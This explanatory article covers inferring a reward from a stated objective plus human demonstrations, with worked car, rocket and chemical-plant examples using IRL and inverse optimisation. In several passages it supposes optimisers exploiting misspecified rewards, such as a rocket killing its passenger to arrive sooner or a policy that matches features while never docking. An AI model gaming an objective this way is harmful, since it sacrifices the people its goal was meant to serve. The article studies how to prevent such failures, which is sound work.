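# Inferring a reward from a stated objective together with demonstrations

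## Stated goals, observed behaviour and the proposal to combine them

In goal completion, a person states part of an AI system's goal, and the system infers the rest from recordings of people pursuing that goal. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed the approach in a January 2016 forum post and named it a week later. Robotics and machine learning have similar methods under other names. Most build on inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour.

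Armstrong's example is a car whose only instruction is to get someone to the airport as fast as possible. The instruction leaves out a maximum speed, a maximum acceleration, the traffic rules and the survival of the passengers and everyone else on the road. Armstrong calls the travel time a stated objective and the omitted variables unstated objectives, or unstated preferences. The post, *Extending the stated objectives*, is dated 13 January 2016 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong, but a second copy there is dated 19 January.

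In ordinary driving, the two kinds of objective rarely diverge. A car could train on thousands of airport trips without encountering one in which the driver killed the passengers to save time. Strong optimisation can make the objectives diverge. Armstrong cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising some variables will often push the others to extreme values, including ones people care about. One response is to keep the world close to its usual state, so that the old correlations hold. Armstrong wanted a more direct solution, an AI that would work out what people left unsaid and act on it.

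Many people can do a task well without being able to write down what makes it well done, so their behaviour is a promising source of information about the reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) admit that they can drive competently but could not confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give the same reason for learning from demonstrations in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, and add that a robot can exploit a badly designed reward in ways its designer never wanted.

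### A driver on a grid

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, where a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ.

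Suppose a town has six blocks in two rows of three. The bottom row, from left to right, is home, a street in front of a school, and the airport. The top row is all ordinary streets. A driver travels from home to the airport, moving to a neighbouring block each time. The route past the school takes two moves, and the route through the top row takes four.

A feature is a measurable property of a state or action. This town needs two: φ₁ equals 1 in every block except the airport, so it counts turns spent travelling, and φ₂ equals 1 only in the school street. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features,

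R(s,a) = w·φ(s,a) = w₁φ₁(s,a) + w₂φ₂(s,a).

The feature expectations of a policy π are the average discounted totals of the features it produces, μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)]. Because the reward is linear in the features, the value of a policy is w·μ(π). With γ = 0.9, the two routes compare as follows.

| Route | Travelling, μ₁ | School street, μ₂ | Value if w = (−1, 0) | Value if w = (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
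| Through the school street | 1.90 | 0.90 | −1.90 | −3.70 |
| Around it | 3.44 | 0 | −3.44 | −3.44 |

With weights (−1, 0), which express only the instruction to arrive fast, the car drives past the school. A driver who also wants to avoid the school street, and gives it a weight of −2, drives around it.

### From behaviour back to a reward

IRL runs this calculation in reverse. It takes the decision process without its reward, along with demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions by someone doing the task. It returns a reward function under which those demonstrations make sense. For a linear reward, this means a set of weights.

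Many rewards pass that test. A driver who goes around the school is acting optimally under (−1, −2), but also under (−1, −50) and (−10, −20). The weights (0, −1) fit too, since a driver who cares only about avoiding the school street loses nothing by taking the long way. So do the weights (0, 0), because when nothing earns or costs anything, every route is optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised the whole set of rewards that make a given policy optimal. Jordan Alexander explains their condition in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). If the policy always takes action a₁, then for every other action a the vector R of state rewards must satisfy

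(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0,

where P₁ and Pₐ are the transition matrices of the two actions. The inverse matrix turns rewards into the long-run value of each state under the policy, so the inequality requires a₁ to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that a leads to. R = 0 always satisfies it, and so does any solution multiplied by a positive number. Ng and Russell chose among the solutions by preferring a large gap between the best action and the next best, and rewards that are zero in most states. Armstrong was wary of that second preference, since a goal with too few parts is what makes the airport car dangerous to begin with.

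Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can perform about as well as the demonstrator without identifying the true reward. It starts from an arbitrary policy and looks for the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until the margin falls below a small ε. A suitable random mixture of the collected policies has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's. For any true weight vector of length at most 1, the mixture's value differs from the demonstrator's by at most ε, since |w·μ(π) − w·μ(demonstrator)| ≤ ‖w‖‖μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)‖. Matching feature expectations is therefore enough to do as well as the demonstrator in the same environment. The algorithm need not recover the true weights, and its guarantee does not extend to a robot that moves to a different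 town.

Real drivers are also inconsistent, and if we assume they always act optimally, a single odd trip can rule out every sensible reward. The usual fix is the noisily rational model, in which a demonstrator chooses better options with exponentially higher probability. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies this model to whole paths: P(path | w) = exp(w·f(path)) / Z(w), where f(path) is the undiscounted feature total along the path and Z(w) sums the same exponential over all possible paths. In the town, weights of (−1, −3) give the school route a total of −5 and the detour a total of −4, so the detour is e, or about 2.7, times as likely. IRL then picks the weights that make the recorded trips most probable. All-zero weights no longer fit everything, because they predict that drivers choose all paths with equal probability. The size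 of the weights now matters as well as their ratio, since doubling both makes the detour about 7.4 times as likely as the school route.

Other versions of the model apply the same exponential rule to each action, with the action's long-run value in the exponent. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that two different assumptions about how people choose lead to this rule. Economists assume that the person always picks the best option, but each option carries a momentary private payoff that the observer cannot see. Machine learning researchers assume that the person gains something from keeping choices random. With matching scales, the two assumptions produce identical behaviour, so an observer cannot tell from any number of recorded choices whether a driver who cuts past the school one day in four is careless or had a late passenger on those days.

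Nor does the noise model remove the ambiguity when the reward can take any form. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the full family of rewards that fit a noisy policy π over T steps:

rₜ(s,a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state, and ν assigns any number to each state at each step, except that it must be zero at the end. Every choice of ν yields a different reward but the same behaviour. Stating part of the reward could settle which ν is correct. If someone states the correct reward of one action in every state, we can work backwards from the last step, where ν is zero, to find ν everywhere, and with it the reward of every other action. Kang traces this type of result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. The result requires exact knowledge of the policy and of how actions change the state, as well as a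 stated value for every state, which is far more than "get me to the airport fast" supplies.

Ziebart and colleagues' data are similar to Armstrong's car example. They used GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks to learn weights for 22 path features, covering road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. On held-out trips, a model that assumed drivers take the fastest route matched 72.4% of the distance they drove, and the learned weights matched 78.8%. So "as fast as possible" describes much, but not all, of what taxi drivers do. Some of the gap may still be about time, because the fastest-route model estimated speed from the road alone, while the learned model could also penalize turns, which slow a car down.

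### The proposal

Armstrong's idea was to let the stated objective limit the weights and have an IRL algorithm find the rest. Write C for the set of weight vectors that the statement allows. With the noisily rational model, one way to carry out the proposal is to choose

w in C that maximises Σᵢ log P(pathᵢ | w),

where the sum runs over the demonstrations. Armstrong did not commit to a fitting method, and the same limit could go into an algorithm that assumes optimal behaviour.

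In the town, a passenger who states a penalty of 1 per turn fixes w₁ at −1. If the car then sees an optimal driver go around the school, w₂ must be −1.71 or lower, since the two routes have equal value at −1.71. Each source rules out candidates that the other leaves open: the statement removes (0, 0) and (0, −1), and the demonstration removes (−1, 0). However, w₂ still has no lower bound. The noisily rational model does not provide one if every recorded trip takes the detour, because the data then become more probable as w₂ falls. A prior or a penalty on large weights is needed to keep the estimate from falling indefinitely.

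Armstrong had not tried any of this when he wrote the post, though he planned to soon and thought it "quite likely" that someone already had. He predicted that the method would pick up coincidences present in every successful trip and would learn nothing about variables that never change. A week later, in *Goal completion: the rocket equations*, he gave a test case in which a rocket must reach a space station quickly without harming its passenger. *Goal completion: algorithm ideas*, which followed on 25 January, adapts Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Armstrong concedes in that post that if the agent already knows all the relevant features, completing the goal is "trivial", since it is just IRL with some weights given.

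That concession is right about the algorithm, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee strengthens it. If the agent can match the demonstrator's feature expectations, it does as well as the demonstrator whatever the true reward weights are, so telling it some of those weights adds nothing in that environment. The stated objective helps when demonstrations are few or noisy, or when the agent will work in a new environment, which are the cases Armstrong lists.

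An experiment by Abbeel and Ng suggests how much a stated objective could reduce the number of demonstrations needed. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 regions and gave each region a reward with probability 0.1. One version of their learner knew which regions carried rewards, but not how large the rewards were, so it had about six weights to fit instead of 64. By their theorem, 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ) demonstrations are sufficient, where k is the number of features and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Going from 64 features to six cuts that number more than tenfold. The theorem doesn't establish that this many demonstrations are necessary, and the grid's rewards really were linear in the features. Still, people can often list what matters, even without saying how much.

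### Two meanings of "constraint"

Armstrong wrote that stated objectives can form constraints on the reward. In the literature, "constraint" means something else, and the difference changes what an agent does.

A constraint on the reward limits which reward functions the learner may consider. Examples are "each turn costs 1" and "entering the school street is never good", which sets w₂ ≤ 0. Constraints can also come from sources other than a person's statements. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shrinks the set of feasible rewards by penalising those that make actions no demonstrator took appear optimal. When many rewards remain, it selects one that separates the demonstrators as widely as possible from a policy known to be bad. Both steps restrict the learner's hypotheses about the reward without forbidding the agent any action.

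A constraint on behaviour limits what the agent may do, whatever the reward. Its standard form is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds a cost function c(s,a) and a budget d to the ordinary kind. The agent looks for the policy that

maximises E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ)] subject to E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] ≤ d.

If c is 1 in the school street and d is 0, the agent may not enter the street. Constraint inference, also called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, is the problem of learning c or the forbidden states from demonstrations, usually with the stated reward taken as given.

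On an ordinary day, a penalty and a prohibition produce the same trip. If one car receives a reward of −5 for using the school street and another treats the street as closed, both take the four-move detour. If roadworks lengthen the detour to ten moves, the first car's total reward is −6.51 for the detour and −6.40 for the school street, so it drives past the school. The second car still takes the detour. Demonstrations from before the roadworks fit both cars equally well, so a designer can't use them to choose between the penalty and the prohibition.

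### How a statement can enter the inference

Armstrong's version uses the statement as a limit, so the learner may choose only weights inside C. If the statement is wrong, no amount of contrary behaviour can correct the error.

A designer can keep the stated reward as a fixed term and learn a second term, g, so that R = R_stated + g. If g can be any function, it can cancel the stated term, and R can be any reward. The stated reward therefore constrains the result only to the extent that the method keeps g small or simple.

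Constraint inference keeps the stated reward fixed and attributes departures from it to unknown prohibitions. Going around the school earns 1.54 less stated reward than the short route, so a learner that assumes the driver wants speed will infer that something on the short route is prohibited.

The last option is to treat the statement as fallible evidence, produced by a person who has some weights in mind and chooses words imperfectly. If the words and the behaviour are independent once the weights are given, then

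P(w | statement, demonstrations) ∝ P(w) · P(statement | w) · P(demonstrations | w).

A commenter on Armstrong's rocket post argued for this approach because what people say is evidence about their goals, just as their actions are. Armstrong agreed that it would be right given extreme computing power, but asked whether the cruder method could help weaker systems. The commenter replied that existing IRL algorithms already solved the problem in principle, so Armstrong would have to show where they fail in practice and that his change improves them.

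## A worked example: a rocket told only to arrive quickly

Armstrong's rocket example is simple enough to work through by hand, so we can check what the stated objective contributes and what the demonstrations add to it. He doesn't report an experiment in either of his two posts about it.

In the first *Goal completion* post, a rocket carries a passenger along a line of squares to a space station, where it must come to rest. Each turn, the rocket moves by its current speed, and then the agent changes that speed by a whole number from −3 to 3. The agent knows these rules and knows that a change of ±3 kills the passenger. Its stated reward is −1 for every turn until it docks. This omits a penalty of 1000 for the passenger's death and a penalty of 10 for a change of ±2, which makes the passenger uncomfortable. The agent also has recordings of human pilots, who fly perfectly under the full reward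 and only use changes of ±1 and 0.

The pilots avoid ±2 because two changes of +1 add up to the same total as one change of +2, with a combined penalty of 2 instead of 11. The two smaller changes also carry the rocket further, so the pilot can shorten the trip to compensate and still do better overall.

Armstrong placed the station less than 250,000 squares away because, on a long enough trip, ±3 saves more than 1000 turns, and the best plan is then to kill the passenger. In the first post, the penalty for the death applies only once, so killing the passenger becomes the best plan at about 1.4 million squares, where ±3 cuts the trip from roughly 2,370 turns to 1,370. Armstrong concedes that even his "true reward function" fails to capture everything people want. A commenter suggested subtracting 1000 for every turn that the passenger is dead. Armstrong objected that after an accidental death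 the agent would go on losing reward forever, and the commenter proposed ending the penalty on arrival. The commenter also warned against the reverse scheme, which gives the agent 1000 for each turn that the passenger is alive and still travelling, because the rocket would then do best by never arriving.

### When the agent knows every feature

The second *Goal completion* post puts the rocket 36 squares from the station and describes the reward with four features. φ₀ is 1 when the rocket is docked, φ₁ is 1 on every turn, φ₂ is 1 for a change of ±2, and φ₃ is 1 for a change of ±3. The true weights are proportional to (1, −1, −10, −1000). The first two weights cancel once the rocket has docked, so its reward is then zero. The stated objective gives the agent the first two weights.

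An agent that knows all four features can run Abbeel and Ng's algorithm but consider only weights whose first two entries are in the ratio 1 to −1. Armstrong calls this case "trivial". The true weights satisfy the restriction, so he expects the search to converge on the pilots' behaviour as usual.

The statement still gives the agent a unit, the turn, for measuring every other penalty. As in the town example, it also rules out some rewards that fit the recordings, such as one that counts only comfort.

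To show how a statement helps with noisy demonstrations, Armstrong imagines that people have told an agent to price a human life at $5.8 million. The agent then watches them act as if a life were worth somewhat more on some days and less on others. Because the price is fixed, the agent can dismiss these variations as noise, whereas it might otherwise fit them or average them into a price of its own. But an agent that treats the stated price as fixed would also dismiss good evidence that the price was wrong.

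A statement can also supply a trade-off that is missing from the recordings. The pilots use neither ±2 nor ±3, so their behaviour does not show how much worse death is than discomfort. Armstrong suggests that actuaries may already have worked out a similar ratio, which a designer could give to the agent.

### How much one trip reveals

In his posts, Armstrong does not calculate how closely the pilots' behaviour determines the discomfort penalty. The calculation is short if the rocket flies along a straight line and we leave out ±3 and discounting. Let d be the penalty for one use of ±2, measured in turns. Its true value is 10.

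The distance the rocket covers is the sum of its speeds on each turn. A pilot who uses only accelerations of ±1 reaches a speed of 6 and then slows down again, covering 1 + 2 + … + 6 + … + 2 + 1 = 36 squares in 12 turns. (Armstrong's post gives both 12 and 13 turns for this trip. It takes 12 if the count stops when the rocket comes to rest at the station.) Any faster trip requires an acceleration of ±2 on at least one turn.

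| Length of trip | Fewest uses of ±2 | Farthest reach with one use fewer | Turns saved | Smallest d that makes the 12-turn trip at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 turns | 2 | 35 squares | 1 | 1/2 |
| 10 turns | 3 | 34 squares | 2 | 2/3 |
| 9 turns | 5 | 34 squares | 3 | 3/5 |

One 10-turn trip changes the speed by +2, +1, +2, +1, 0, −1, −1, −1, −1 and −2. The rocket moves at speeds of 2, 3, 5, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 before it stops, so it covers 36 squares. Every trip takes at least 9 turns, because 8 turns cover at most 32 squares even if every change is ±2.

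The pilot chose 12 turns over all of these, so 11 + 2d, 10 + 3d and 9 + 5d must each be at least 12. The 10-turn trip gives the tightest lower bound, d ≥ 2/3. The true penalty is fifteen times this bound, and a thousand more recordings of the same trip would not change the bound.

The gap matters when the rocket flies to a different destination. Suppose a learner sets the unstated penalty d to 2/3, the smallest value the recording allows. For a station 100 squares away, the demonstrator would take 20 turns using ±1. The learner prefers a 17-turn trip with four uses of ±2 because it calculates the cost as 17 + 4 × 2/3, or about 19.7, when the true cost is 57.

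A recording from a slightly different distance would prevent this mistake. From 35 squares away, using ±2 once shortens the trip from 12 turns to 11, so a pilot who doesn't use it shows that d is at least 1. With d = 1, the learner also chooses the 20-turn trip at distance 100. However, trips that start from rest can never raise this lower limit above 1, because a pilot can replace any ±2 with two changes of ±1, adding at most one turn, so pilots starting from rest fly the same way whether the penalty is 2 turns or 1,000.

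Pilots who are already moving reveal more about the penalty for using −2. Suppose a rocket is 50 squares from the station and approaching at speed 10. Slowing by 1 each turn takes 55 squares, so a gentle pilot overshoots by 5 and comes back, which takes 15 turns in all. Using −2 once would bring the rocket to rest at the station in 9 turns, so a pilot who overshoots must put the penalty at 6 turns or more. At speed 30 with 444 squares to go, the gentle trip takes 40 turns, and using −2 once reduces it to 29. Armstrong's pilots would use −2 here, which would show that the penalty is at most 11 turns.

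Armstrong suggests recording people in unusual or urgent situations, such as a rocket carrying desperately needed medical supplies. These recordings can also put an upper bound on the penalty. If each turn of delay is more than 15 times as bad as usual, the 10-turn trip from 36 squares becomes better than the 12-turn trip, and the pilot starts using ±2. But the agent can estimate the penalty from that choice only if it knows how urgent the pilot thought the delivery was.

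### When a feature is missing

So far the agent has known that discomfort might matter, but not how much. In the first post, the rocket's state records whether the passenger is alive but contains nothing about comfort. Armstrong expected an agent to notice that pilots avoid ±3, which leads to a state with a dead passenger, and to infer that this state might be penalized. The agent would also notice that pilots avoid ±2, which leads to no new kind of state, and infer that the action itself must be penalized.

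The second *Goal completion* post tries to turn that reasoning into a procedure. For simplicity, it removes ±3. The agent knows φ₀ and φ₁ and their weights, but φ₂ is missing from its list of features. Under the stated weights alone, the best policy is to dock in 9 turns. (Armstrong's 9-turn route uses ±2 eight times, although five are enough. The agent has no reason to prefer either version.) The pilots dock three turns later, so no policy that is optimal for the stated weights can match their feature expectations.

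Armstrong then considers relaxing the stated objective so that the agent may also try the reverse weights, (−1, 1). These reward every turn spent away from the station, so the best policy under them is to fly about at random and never dock. By mixing this policy with the fast one, the agent can match the pilots exactly on both known features. The pilots arrive three turns later than the fast route does, so their discounted total for being docked is γ³ times as large. The agent therefore chooses at random at the start, taking the fast route with probability γ³ and otherwise never docking.

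With γ = 0.9, the pilots' total is 2.82 and the fast route's is 3.87, so the agent takes the fast route 73% of the time. On the other 27% of trips, the passenger never arrives. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm would accept this result because the feature expectations match. Their guarantee doesn't apply here because the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features on the agent's list.

Recording more trips doesn't solve the problem. Armstrong imagines a "cosmic wind" that gives the rocket a random starting position and speed, so the pilots show what they do in many more states. A mixture of fast docking and never docking can still reproduce the pilots' average on the two known features. Varied starts help an agent estimate the weight of a feature it has, but this agent has no feature for discomfort.

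The agent therefore has to guess a feature. Armstrong's procedure starts with a fairly short list of candidates, which could come from a person, a prior over likely features or a neural network trained on the data. The agent scores each candidate by how well it separates the pilots' actions from those of the mixed policy. For this, Armstrong suggests statistical methods such as linear discriminant analysis, which finds the combination of measurements that best separates two groups. The agent adds the highest-scoring feature, computes a new policy and compares it with the pilots' behaviour. If the two still differ, it adds another feature and repeats.

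The same five changes of speed are available in every state, so features that depend only on the action are natural candidates. The pilots mostly use ±1, the fast policy mostly uses ±2, and the random policy uses all five. Three features separate the pilots from these two policies well: "changes speed by ±2", "changes speed by +2" and "changes speed by −2". The first is correct, but an agent might well try the second before it. The agent would then learn to speed up gently while still braking hard, and would dock in 11 turns. The pilots take 12, so the next round would add "changes speed by −2" with its own weight.

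The result depends mostly on the initial list of candidate features. If the list were unrestricted, the agent could invent a feature that equals 1 exactly where the mixed policy departs from the pilots, and this would score perfectly. It could also add a separate feature for each of the 50,000 state-action combinations. Armstrong rejects both because the resulting reward could go badly wrong in a new setting. He says what kinds of thing could supply a better list, but does not construct one for anything beyond the rocket.

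Armstrong also writes that once the agent adds the correct feature, it will immediately converge on the correct reward and behaviour. In the numbers above, every penalty from 2/3 of a turn upwards fits the recorded trip, so the agent converges on the correct behaviour but not on the correct reward. Armstrong's last step partly deals with this by letting the agent ask people whether a feature is a good one before adding it. He thinks asking is especially worthwhile when the weights could vary widely without changing the result. This is true of the discomfort penalty, so the agent should ask about it even after it has learned to fly like the pilots.

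### Objections and replies

The commenter who wanted to treat a person's words as evidence saw goal completion as ordinary IRL with a wrong reward added as a hint, and thought the hint did not make the problem much easier in terms of information.

The missing-feature case gives Armstrong a better answer than his appeal to weaker systems. An agent that holds the stated weights fixed finds that it can't match the pilots, which is a sign that its list of features is incomplete, although it doesn't show which feature is missing. An ordinary IRL agent with the same two features can choose their weights, so it can reach the mixed policy and stop there without detecting the problem.

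Another commenter on the first *Goal completion* post argued that the stated reward is useless without a prior over the missing part. For all the agent knows, the true reward contains a hidden bonus of 2 per turn. Added to the stated −1, this makes every turn worth +1, so the rocket should stay away from the station. The reversed weights in the second post have the same effect. The commenter proposed treating the stated reward as a hint that approximates the true reward well across the problems and solutions people have thought about. For example, "+1 per paper clip" is a reasonable guide to running a paper clip factory in the ways its owners have in mind. Armstrong agreed and said he wanted to see if he could build up to this in his model.

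The rocket example shows why such a prior is hard to write. A prior that favours small corrections to the stated reward rules out the hidden bonus, but it also pulls the discomfort penalty down towards 2/3. The unstated penalties are 10 and 1000 times the stated one. A suitable prior would have to allow very large penalties on particular actions while making it unlikely that the passenger secretly wants to be late.

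Suppose the pilots spend ten turns on a paper checklist before moving, and the agent could do the same checks in one. A commenter asked whether the agent would sit still for ten turns out of "artificial superstition". Armstrong replied that separating noise from performance was the next step, once the agent could copy correctly. He said an agent that mistook some human biases for values would waste a lot of effort, but might not do as much harm as it could. His model avoids the issue by assuming perfect pilots. Someone replied that human bias and error were "the real heart of this problem" and worried that Armstrong had listed them among the subtleties to add later.

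The most constructive suggestion in the thread used shadow prices, an idea from linear programming. A linear program minimises a weighted sum of quantities, subject to limits on other weighted sums of those quantities. The commenter's example was a shopper who wants the cheapest diet that supplies enough of each nutrient. The shadow price of a nutrient is the amount the shopper would save if the requirement fell by one unit. It is zero when the cheapest diet already contains more than enough of that nutrient, because relaxing the requirement would not make the diet any cheaper. Solving a second linear program gives the shadow prices. *Duality*, a textbook chapter hosted by Stanford, introduces this second program as the dual of the first.

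In the first post, the rocket also has dice in its windshield, which fly off if it passes the station without stopping. Raising the penalty for losing them would not change the best trip, but lowering the penalty for discomfort far enough would, because the rocket could then arrive sooner. The commenter thought an agent could look for such limits in the experts' trips and report how large a penalty each one implies. It might tell the pilots there seems to be an unstated penalty of at least some amount for changing speed by more than 1, and ask whether this is a real constraint or only "a lack of creativity on the part of the experts".

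For the 36-square trip, that amount is the 2/3 of a turn calculated above, but the agent could not find it by relaxing the limit one unit at a time. The rocket moves in whole turns, so at this distance one use of ±2 saves nothing, two uses save one turn, and three save two. The agent would have to compare several relaxations to find the best rate. It could then tell the pilots that they had taken two extra turns to avoid three sharp changes of speed, and ask how many extra turns they would have been willing to take.

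## Writing the stated objective as limits on the reward or on behaviour

The rocket's pilots might say they would accept up to ten extra turns to avoid one sharp change of speed. A learner that fits the reward with a linear program can add this preference directly as another inequality.

### Extra lines in a linear program

The linear program in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* requires every demonstrated action to be at least as good as the alternatives. Write q(s,a) for the long-run reward of taking action a in state s and then following the demonstrator. If a* is the demonstrated action, the program is to

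maximise Σₛ [q(s,a*) − maxₐ q(s,a)] − λ‖R‖₁

subject to q(s,a*) ≥ q(s,a) for every state s and every other action a, and |R(s)| ≤ R_max.

The sum measures how much better the demonstrated actions are than the next best ones. ‖R‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, and λ sets how strongly the program favours rewards that are mostly zero. Without the bound R_max, the program could widen the gap without limit by scaling up every reward. All the inequalities are linear in R, so a designer can add any other linear condition on the reward.

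In the six-block town, suppose a driver takes the four-move detour around the school. The detour must score at least as well as the school route, so w₂ ≤ 1.71w₁, and at least as well as driving around forever, so w₁ ≤ 0. The other routes add no further constraints. Only the direction of the vector (w₁, w₂) affects which route is best, and the two inequalities leave a wedge of possible directions about 30° wide, out of 360°. Five kinds of statement affect this wedge as follows.

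| Statement | Added line | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Each turn costs 1 | w₁ = −1 | Every w₂ of −1.71 or lower |
| Passing the school is as bad as five turns | w₂ = 5w₁ | A single direction |
| Passing the school is never good | w₂ ≤ 0 | The whole wedge |
| The school matters more than a turn | w₂ ≤ w₁ | The whole wedge |
| Passing the school is at most four times as bad as a turn | w₂ ≥ 4w₁ | About 16° |

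The known ratio is the most informative, since it leaves only the scale open. The sign and the order of importance rule out no further weights because the trip already implies both. They are more useful when demonstrations leave the sign or order open. For example, the rocket pilots' recordings do not show whether death is worse than discomfort, and a stated order would settle that. The last line bounds the school penalty on the side that the trip leaves open, so more recordings of the same trip could not replace it. All-zero weights satisfy every line except the first, and a designer has to exclude them separately, for instance by requiring w₁ ≤ −1.

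With w₁ fixed at −1, the program still has to choose a value for w₂. Suppose it uses only the driver's choice at home, keeps both weights between −10 and 10, and maximizes the gap between the two routes minus λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each unit by which w₂ falls widens the gap by 0.9 and adds λ to the amount subtracted. The program therefore returns −10 if λ is below 0.9 and −1.71 if λ is above 0.9. The first value is the bound the designer set and the second is the smallest penalty that explains the trip, so neither is an estimate of how much the driver minds passing the school.

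### When the statement and the behaviour disagree

Suppose a passenger says that each turn costs 1 and that passing the school adds at most 1 more, but the driver goes around it anyway. No weights satisfy both, so the linear program has no solution. A slack variable allows a line to fail at a price. The two lines become

−1.54 − 0.9w₂ ≥ −ξ for the trip, and w₂ ≥ −1 − ζ for the statement,

where ξ and ζ cannot be negative, and the program minimises Aξ + Bζ. The designer chooses the prices A and B. If the statement is right, ξ is the reward that the driver wasted by going around. If the trip is right, ζ is the amount by which the passenger understated the penalty.

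Keeping w₂ at −1 makes ξ equal to 0.64, and moving it to −1.71 makes ζ equal to 0.71. Because both penalties are linear, the program sets w₂ to −1.71 if B is less than 0.9A and to −1 if B is greater, rather than to a value in between. With ten identical trips, each with its own slack, the threshold rises to 9A, so enough contrary behaviour can override any statement that has a finite penalty.

Slack is useful even without a stated objective. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), when the reward is a weighted sum of features, there may be no weights that make the demonstrated policy optimal, so the program has to penalise violations instead of forbidding them. With or without a stated objective, the data do not determine the penalty sizes. A probabilistic model derives them from assumptions about how often people misstate the objective or make mistakes in their demonstrations.

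### The nearest objective that explains a choice

In operations research, which applies mathematics to planning and logistics, a related method called inverse optimisation starts with the stated objective and changes it as little as possible. Ahuja and Orlin (2001), in *Inverse Optimization*, consider someone who has a list of costs c and an observed choice x₀ that may not be the cheapest under those costs. The task is to find new costs d that

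minimise ‖d − c‖ subject to d·x₀ ≤ d·x for every feasible choice x.

If the original problem is a linear program, the inverse problem is provably one too, provided that we measure distance by either the total change or the largest single change in the costs. For shortest-path problems where every cost is equally easy to change, one ordinary shortest-path calculation solves the total-change version.

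The town example shows how much the answer depends on the measure of distance. If every move has a stated cost of 1 and there is no discounting, the school route costs 2 and the detour, which the driver takes, costs 4.

| What may change | Nearest costs that explain the detour | New cost of each route |
|---|---|---|
| Any move, with the smallest total change | The first move of the detour falls from 1 to −1 | 2 |
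| Any move, with the smallest largest change | Detour moves fall to 2/3 and school-route moves rise to 4/3 | 2⅔ |
| Only the move into the school street | That move rises from 1 to 3 | 4 |

The first row follows Ahuja and Orlin's rule, which lowers costs along the observed route. This implies that the driver enjoys the street at the start of the detour. Raising the cost of the school route by 2 would be an equally small change, so we cannot tell from the distance whether the driver likes one street or dislikes the other. The third row is closest to goal completion, because the cost of time stays as stated and only the school penalty is unknown.

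The two routes have equal costs in all three rows, so a car that plans with these costs may still drive past the school. As with the rocket, the nearest objective includes only the smallest penalty that explains the recording.

For some purposes, the smallest change is the right one. In one of Ahuja and Orlin's applications, a planner sets tolls on a road network and wants the lowest ones that would make drivers spread themselves efficiently. A survey by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), also called *Inverse Optimization*, separates such design problems from estimation problems, where the aim is to learn what led people to act as they did. In estimation, choosing the objective nearest to the stated one assumes that the stated one was almost right.

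The survey also gives a version for Markov decision processes. It looks for a reward R and state values v that

minimise ‖R − R_stated‖

subject to v(s) = R(s,a*) + γE[v(s′)] for the demonstrated action, and v(s) ≥ R(s,a) + γE[v(s′)] for every other action.

The inferred reward is the stated reward plus a correction g, with g as small as the demonstrations allow. When people are inconsistent, requiring the reward to explain every decision exactly may rule out every sensible reward. Chan and colleagues describe an alternative that replaces this requirement with a penalty for each decision the reward fails to explain. A weight κ sets how much closeness to the stated reward matters relative to these penalties. They also remark that inverse optimisation and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) developed in parallel, with little exchange between them.

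Problems with whole-number decisions are harder because their optimality conditions do not reduce to a few equations. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (2025) presents a method for these problems that keeps the inferred costs close to a stated cost vector. It found costs that made the given solution optimal to within a gap of 10⁻² in 95% of test problems, and to within 10⁻⁵ in 68%.

### What planners at a chemical plant cared about

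*Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (Dixit, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to human decisions. The researchers used 70 production plans from a plant run by the chemical company Dow. The plant makes eight products in a fixed order, and planners decide how long to run each one. The researchers knew the physical limits and business rules but not the objective, so they interviewed a planner and drew up seven candidates: the cost of holding stock, four penalties for stock outside its desired range, a penalty for irregular production cycles and a penalty for gaps in production.

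The interview supplied the list and the plans supplied the weights. For each recorded plan i, the weights had to satisfy

cost of plan i ≤ cost of any feasible plan + εᵢ,

and the program minimised the total slack plus a penalty on large weights. There are far too many feasible plans to list, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It fits weights against the alternatives found so far, then searches for a feasible plan that is cheaper under those weights than the planner's own and adds it to the list.

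The cost of holding stock received a weight of zero, although it was the only cost that the company could directly express in money. A model that used this cost alone predicted much lower stocks than the planners kept. The largest penalties were for running short. The planner confirmed that nobody calculates holding costs when making a plan, because planners control stock by keeping it within the desired ranges. The weight of zero therefore does not show that they are indifferent to the cost. If a designer had fixed that cost as the stated reward, with a weight taken from the accounts, the other weights would have had to compensate for a calculation that nobody makes.

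The planner also rejected some of the researchers' interpretations. The weights suggested that planners balance idle time against stock levels, but the planner said they almost never idle the plant on purpose. The recorded plans contain a few short gaps, which the researchers could not explain, and a very high penalty on idle time would have made those plans look badly wrong. One sentence from the planner, written as a lower limit on the weight for idle time, could have corrected this.

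### Advice alongside demonstrations

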